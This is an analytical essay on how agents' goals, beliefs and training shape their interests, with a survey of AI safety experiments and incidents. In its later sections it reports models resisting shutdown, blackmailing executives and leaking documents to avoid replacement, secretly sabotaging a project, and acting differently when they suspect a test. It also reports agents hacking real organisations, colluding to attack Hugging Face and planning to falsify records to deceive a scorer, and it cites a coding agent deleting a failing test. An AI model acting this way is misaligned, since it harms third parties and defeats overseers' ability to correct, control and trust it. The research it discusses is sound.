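An agent can also fail to know its interests because it is wrong about its goals. Suppose the chess robot gets one unit of utility from each game it plays, whether or not it wins. To save time, it keeps a written summary of its goals, which wrongly lists its goal as winning as often as possible. It can play ten games against an expert and win two, or play five games against a beginner and win them all. It consults the summary and chooses the beginner, although its beliefs about both opponents are accurate. Playing the expert would have given it ten units of utility instead of five.

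This example assumes that the summary is a mistaken description of the robot's goal. But while the robot follows the summary, it acts like a robot that wants to win, so it might be more accurate to say that winning has become its goal. One way to tell is to show the robot how the summary differs from its original goal. If it corrects the summary because it would rather play more games, the summary was only a belief about its goal. If it keeps the summary and stops caring about how many games it plays, that is evidence that its goal has changed.

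Some people who work on AI expect the same thing to happen with agents built from language models. Such an agent might at first treat a user's request as its main goal, then reason about its training, instructions and past behaviour and conclude that it wants something else. Others doubt that reasoning would have this effect. People can't stop being thirsty by thinking about why they get thirsty, and training may make the drive to follow instructions just as hard to reason away. Hunger strikers are a partial counterexample, because they still feel hungry but act on a goal they adopted by reasoning.

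When an agent changes its mind about what its goal is, it may have discovered a goal it already had or acquired a new one. It will act the same way from then on in either case, but its earlier interests differ. Suppose a coding agent thinks its goal is to make a program pass its tests, and deletes a test that keeps failing. Later it decides that it wants the program to work. If it wanted that all along, deleting the test was against its interests. If it has only just acquired this goal, deleting the test served the goal it had at the time.

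There may be no fact about which of these happened. A system trained in many different situations could pursue one goal in some of them and another goal in others, with no fact about which it would pursue in a new situation. It would then have no settled interest where the goals conflict, but it could still have an interest in something both goals require, such as keeping its copy of the code.

### When an agent is part of the world it models

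Savage's framework treats the state of the world as independent of what the agent does. Joyce describes a condition due to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that the agent must be certain of this independence for us to use Savage's theorem to measure how well acts bring about good results. Many agents shouldn't be certain of it, such as the company manager in Baccelli's example, whose effort affects how likely each level of profit is. The manager also dislikes effort, so the utilities depend on the act too. Baccelli shows that the two effects can cancel out, leaving the manager with the same preferences as someone who thinks profits are beyond their control. So an observer may be unable to tell from an agent's preferences whether it thinks it can influence the world.

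The agent's beliefs can also influence the world, because its memory is part of the world and other agents may read it. Suppose the robot's owner checks its map each morning. She locks the corridor if the map shows it as open and leaves it open if the map shows it as blocked. A robot that thinks the corridor is open then does better by turning left, and one that thinks it is blocked does better by turning right. The two robots have the same goals but different interests because, as with the placebo, their beliefs affect the results of their acts.

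We can't help either robot by correcting its map before the owner's check, because she would respond to the correction, and a map showing the corridor as open would soon be wrong. Even Railton's idealised adviser could do no better than tell the robot to turn right and withhold the reason until the owner had gone.

An agent in this position also needs to predict itself. Jeffrey's framework allows for this, since the agent assigns credences to propositions that include its own acts. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent can sensibly have credences about an act while deciding whether to do it. Steele and Stefánsson note that Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz think such credences are meaningful and often necessary. The agent's model of itself will usually be incomplete. A robot whose memory is a small part of a building can't generally store every detail of the building, including its own memory,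 so it may not have room to represent some facts about itself that affect its interests.

Now suppose the owner ignores the map and predicts which way the robot will turn. She locks the corridor if she expects it to turn right, and she is almost always correct. Robots that turn right nearly always get 0, and robots that turn left get 0.5. But when a robot is about to turn left, the corridor is almost certainly open, and turning right would get it 0.8.

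Whether turning right is in this robot's interest depends on how we understand "the chance of an outcome if the agent does the act". Turning right is better for the robot if we hold the owner's prediction fixed and ask what the act would cause, but turning left is better if we ask how robots that make each turn usually fare. Decision theorists disagree about which calculation a rational agent should use, as they do about Sia and the predictor who gives her paperclips. The definition of objective interest used so far is based on what an act would cause, so under that definition turning right is in the robot's interest. But if someone could choose the robot's policy before the owner made her prediction, a policy of turning left would serve the robot's goals better.

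## How interests come to shape behaviour

An interest in turning right at the junction can lead an agent to do so in two ways. The agent may correctly believe that the corridor is open and act on that belief. Or a past process, such as natural selection or training, may have favoured turning right in places like this, whatever the agent believes.

### Accurate belief in competent agents

Bostrom relies on belief when he claims that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise their true instrumental reasons. Two theorems support a version of this claim by showing that an agent can't do well at many different tasks without learning how its environment works.

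*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that receive goals such as "fix the machine, or else find an engineer and report the fault". The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the largest number of steps the agent may have to complete in sequence. An agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, if δ is 0.1 and the best policy would achieve a goal 80% of the time, the agent achieves it at least 72% of the time.

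Richens and colleagues show how to work out the environment's probabilities from such an agent's choices. Suppose a door sometimes sticks. We ask a robot to try it 100 times and let it choose whether success means the door opening at most 50 times or more than 50 times. A competent robot chooses whichever is more likely. If we repeat this with other numbers in place of 50 and the robot switches its choice at about 30, the door probably opens about 30% of the time.

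If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.07 for one that can handle depth 101. So the longer the tasks an agent can do, the more accurately its behaviour must reflect the environment. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues trained agents that failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The average error still fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals.

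In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents whose environment changes. In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows this but can't experiment on the patients to find out what difference it makes. To keep making good decisions after many such changes, the doctor must know how treatments, diseases and symptoms affect one another. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes with a large enough range of known changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, and that the model is exact if the agent's decisions are optimal. The agent can also use this model to pursue other goals that depend on the same variables.

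These theorems close part of the gap between interests and beliefs. A robot that can reliably reach any room in a building, in any order, can't also be badly wrong about which corridors are usually open. But the assumptions exclude many of the facts that matter most for convergence:

- Richens and colleagues assume that the agent can get from every state to every other state. No agent can return from permanent shutdown, so the theorem doesn't cover environments where that is possible.
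- They also assume that the agent observes the whole state of the environment. The chess robot whose owner secretly plans to unplug it tonight doesn't.
- Richens and Everitt consider only decisions that don't affect the agent's utility by changing its environment. An agent has an instrumental control incentive only if its decision does have such an effect, so their theorem leaves out every case with such an incentive. They expect that they could extend it, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

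Competent agents can also be wrong about rare events. With P = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 101, the error can be almost 0.005, nearly five times the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard and still treat a one-in-a-thousand event as impossible. Agents that pursue only the immediate results of their next action need no model. Richens and colleagues prove that we can't learn anything about the environment's probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for such goals.

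The theorem shows that an agent's policy contains information about the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. Richens and colleagues also make no claim about what the agent knows in a deeper sense. They note that if we assume only that the agent does well by the standards of its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. An agent can therefore be consistent and still be wrong about the corridor. Success in the actual environment rules this out, but even a very capable agent may not have had any yet if it has just arrived in a new building.

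### Selection without belief

An interest can also shape behaviour without any belief about it. A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of its host's nest. It gets more food as a result, but it doesn't know that this is why it pushes them out. Dennett calls the reason for such behaviour a *free-floating rationale*. The benefit explains the behaviour because cuckoos that pushed out eggs left more descendants than those that didn't.

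Training can do the same within one agent's lifetime, as with Railton's traveller who learned to buy 7-Up without knowing he was dehydrated. Suppose we use reinforcement learning to train the robot at the junction, which currently turns right with probability *p*. After each turn, it moves the probability of the turn it took closer to 1, by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to 0.1 times the reward. The average change in *p* is then

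0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (reward on the right − reward on the left).

If *p* is 0.5, turning right for a reward of 0.8 raises it to 0.54, and turning left for a reward of 0.5 lowers it to 0.475. On average, *p* rises by 0.0075. The formula uses the actual rewards, not credences, so the robot gradually comes to turn right even if it has no beliefs about corridors. Natural selection similarly changes the proportion of animals with an inherited habit, with numbers of offspring instead of rewards.

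But selection can only favour behaviour that sometimes occurs. If *p* is 0.001, the average change is about 0.00003, and if *p* is 0, there is no change. A robot that never turns right because it is certain the corridor is blocked will never get the reward that would change its habit. A false belief can therefore prevent the robot's interest from shaping its behaviour through training, just as it can when the robot deliberates.

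Selection favours whatever led to offspring or reward, which may not be what the agent wants. Pacific salmon, for example, die after they spawn. Their ancestors left many descendants this way, but dying after spawning would be against the interest of a salmon whose final goal was to stay alive. So we can infer from past selection that an agent will serve its own goals only if we assume that those goals roughly match what selection favoured.

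### When beliefs, rewards and facts come apart

Suppose we train a robot in a building where the corridor is always open and the best room is on the right. We then move it to a similar building, where it may receive a report about the corridor.

| The new building | Turn that would serve the robot | Turn if it acts on its beliefs | Turn if it acts on its habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor open, but a false report says it is blocked | Right | Left | Right |
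| Corridor blocked, and a true report says so | Left | Left | Right |
| Corridor blocked, with no report | Left | Right | Right |

An agent does better to act on habit than on belief when its environment hasn't changed but the evidence is misleading. If the environment has changed and the agent has evidence of it, acting on belief works better. When the change leaves no evidence, the agent goes wrong either way.

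Trained systems can combine the two. If the training includes blocked corridors and accurate reports, it will reward the robot for turning left whenever it receives a report that the corridor is blocked. The resulting habit works much like a belief, and it will mislead the robot the first time someone gives it a false report.

The rewards may also be misleading. Suppose a simulator gives the robot a reward of 0.8 for turning right, although the real rooms on the right are useless to it. The robot may learn a habit of turning right, or a false belief that the rooms are good. It may also come to value being on the right for its own sake, in which case turning right serves its new goal. We can't tell which has happened just by watching it turn right in the simulator.

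A system that nobody tried to shut down during training was never rewarded for resisting shutdown. It might still resist later because it works out that staying on would help it achieve its goals, or because training rewarded a more general habit of removing obstacles. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that people's power to override an agent lowers its expected success at almost any goal it treats as settled. But he concedes that knowing the direction of this effect without its size gives us "an incentive, not a prediction". He also considers it an open question whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage.

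### Shutdown before the task is finished

Experiments on *large language models*, which are programs trained to produce text, test the prediction more directly. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models simple tasks and warned them that their machine might shut down before they finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* describes tests with increasingly firm instructions. The mildest asked the models to allow the shutdown, and the firmest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced the resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, still often resisted.

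*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes resisted shutdown. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, which contains an operator's standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message.

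The rival explanation for shutdown resistance is that the instructions were unclear. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. When the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared. BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited* found the same with OpenAI's o4-mini, but warns that this doesn't show resistance can never return.

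These results are evidence against an urge to survive for its own sake, but they are what we would expect if staying on is an instrumental goal. Telling a system that shutdown takes priority over its task changes its goal, which removes its interest in staying on to finish the task. In the online discussion of *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one commenter calls this kind of resistance *narrow* instrumental convergence, because it depends on the system's current task. Another suggests that models recognise that avoiding shutdown is useful for many goals, but don't treat this as a strong enough reason to override an explicit instruction.

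Unclear instructions don't explain every result. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance to shutdown rose from 93% to 97% under the strictest instruction. The Palisade researchers thought that unclear instructions and survival behaviour couldn't fully explain the results.

If resistance is instrumental, it should also fall when shutdown no longer threatens the goal, for example because another system will carry on the work. A study by the AI company Anthropic comes close to testing this.

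### Replacement by a system with the same goals

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) placed sixteen models from several companies in a fictional firm, with access to its email. In the main experiment, the prompt gave the model a goal, such as promoting American interests. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model with a system that had opposing goals, and that he was having an affair. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmailing him seemed the only way to prevent the replacement. In another version, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have the same priorities.

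| Model | Blackmail rate with an assigned goal and an opposed replacement | Blackmail rate with no assigned goal and a like-minded replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% |

GPT-4.1 behaved as an instrumental explanation predicts, but Claude Opus 4's rate hardly changed. This could be evidence that Claude valued its own survival, but some models wrote that they couldn't verify the claim about their successor's priorities. If they really doubted it, they still had a reason to resist, given what they believed. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or assumed that losing them would harm the company. Anthropic suspects a combination of causes. The comparison is also imperfect because the second version removed the assigned goal as well as the conflict.

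Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 4 with eight goals, in four opposing pairs, and no threat of replacement. The model leaked confidential documents to a rival firm under every goal, from 2% of runs when its goal was to put ethical principles first to 84% when it was to promote individual autonomy. The researchers had set up each case so that leaking the documents seemed to serve the assigned goal. The results therefore show that the model would often take a harmful step that appeared to help, but not that the same step would serve most goals, as convergence would require. In control runs with neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run ended in a leak.

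### The same test, described as real or as a test

Anthropic ran one version of the replacement scenario 500 times, with a prompt that told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. This version produced the result most directly relevant to belief.

| What the model stated | Share of runs | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| The situation was real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
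| It was in an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| Neither | 13.8% | Not given |

Every run was an evaluation, so the facts about the environment can't explain the difference. The executive was fictional, and threatening him could not have stopped anyone from replacing the model. If the model believed what it stated, in about 59 runs it blackmailed him to serve an interest it only appeared to have.

But the split doesn't prove that belief caused the behaviour. The researchers didn't assign beliefs to the runs at random, so something else may have affected both what the model stated and what it did. For example, close attention to the contrived details of the story might have made the model more likely both to suspect a test and to not take the threat seriously. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and says it can't be sure of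 any conclusion about the model's "true beliefs".

Even if the stated beliefs were genuine, the low rate in runs the model called evaluations has two possible explanations. The model may have seen no point in threatening a fictional character, or it may have behaved well because it thought examiners were watching. In the second case, good behaviour would be a means to some other goal and might stop once the model thought nobody was checking.

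A later study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), found no such clear split. It placed newer models in simulated workplaces, with 20 runs per model in each scenario. In one scenario, the model worked as a research assistant on a project it had objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the project in 11 runs and openly interfered in another 8. It secretly sabotaged the project in 7 of the 12 runs in which it wrote that it might be in a test, and in 4 of the other 8. Numbers this small are weak evidence either way, but they give no sign that suspecting a test made the model behave better.

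In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in its reasoning that openly cancelling the job would alert the team, who would probably just restart it, so it looked for a subtler way to intervene. This is what acting on a belief-relative reason would look like, since the model chose its means based on how it expected people to respond. But ten other models, though they often interfered openly, never secretly sabotaged the project in a total of 200 runs. They had much the same information and opportunities, so the differences must come from how the models respond to them. Lynch and colleagues caution against ranking models by these results, because they searched for scenarios that produced failures and adapted this one to certain models.

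Results on the original tests have also changed with newer models. *From 8B to frontier*, a 2026 forum post, reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and several recent Claude models misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in every condition, even when the prompt said that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2 blackmailed in 94% of runs. *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* suggests that unclear instructions may explain the original blackmail results too, as in the shutdown experiments. That would fit the finding that Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when it was told directly not to do such things, though 37% is still high for something the prompt explicitly ruled out.

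The low rates on the original tests may not carry over to other situations. Claude Opus 4.6 scored at most 1% on those tests, but in the research-assistant scenario it interfered openly and without authorisation in 13 of 20 runs. It may have learned to avoid blackmail without learning to leave other people's decisions alone.

### Incidents in which agents misjudged their situation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which models had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. A set-up mistake gave them access, and in six runs they broke into the systems of real organisations. These organisations had nothing to do with the exercises, so there is no reason to think that breaking into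 their systems helped the models complete the task.

The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the company it was attacking was real. In two runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. It didn't stop in any of them.
- Claude Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026, and never reconsidered.
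- An unreleased research model treated its targets as simulated for most of its run, then concluded that one was real and stopped.

Anthropic says it found no evidence that any of the models was pursuing a goal of its own, and attributes much of what happened to false beliefs about the environment. That explanation fits the research model well, because the model stopped once it had corrected its belief, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. Anthropic is also describing its own models, and it warns that the three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

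Mythos 5 reached the correct conclusion, then abandoned it for one that allowed the model to continue. If having a goal can make an agent more likely to accept beliefs that let it pursue that goal, better evidence may correct its behaviour less than we expect.

The other incident began when OpenAI tested agents on a set of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, not stealing answers.

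The agents had already found a way to produce the answers, but they didn't submit them because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have got a passing score with what they already had. If a passing score was their goal, they didn't need the attack and carried it out because of a false belief. Correcting that belief would have removed this reason for the attack, but the agents would still have been willing to cheat.

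So hundreds of agents pursued information and access to other people's computers that their apparent goal didn't require. The incident is a reason not to assume that an agent is safe just because harmful behaviour wouldn't be in its interest.

METR's conclusions rely largely on what the agents wrote in their messages and reasoning. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' activity, most of them very long, and delegated much of the analysis to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose during training.

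Training may have mattered as well as belief. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their actions to deceive the scorer, but they seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, even though a scorer with full access could have read that too. METR isn't sure why. The agents may have inferred from what they had read that the scorer would ignore their reasoning. But OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise its models for what they write in their reasoning, so the agents may instead have learned a habit of not worrying about it.
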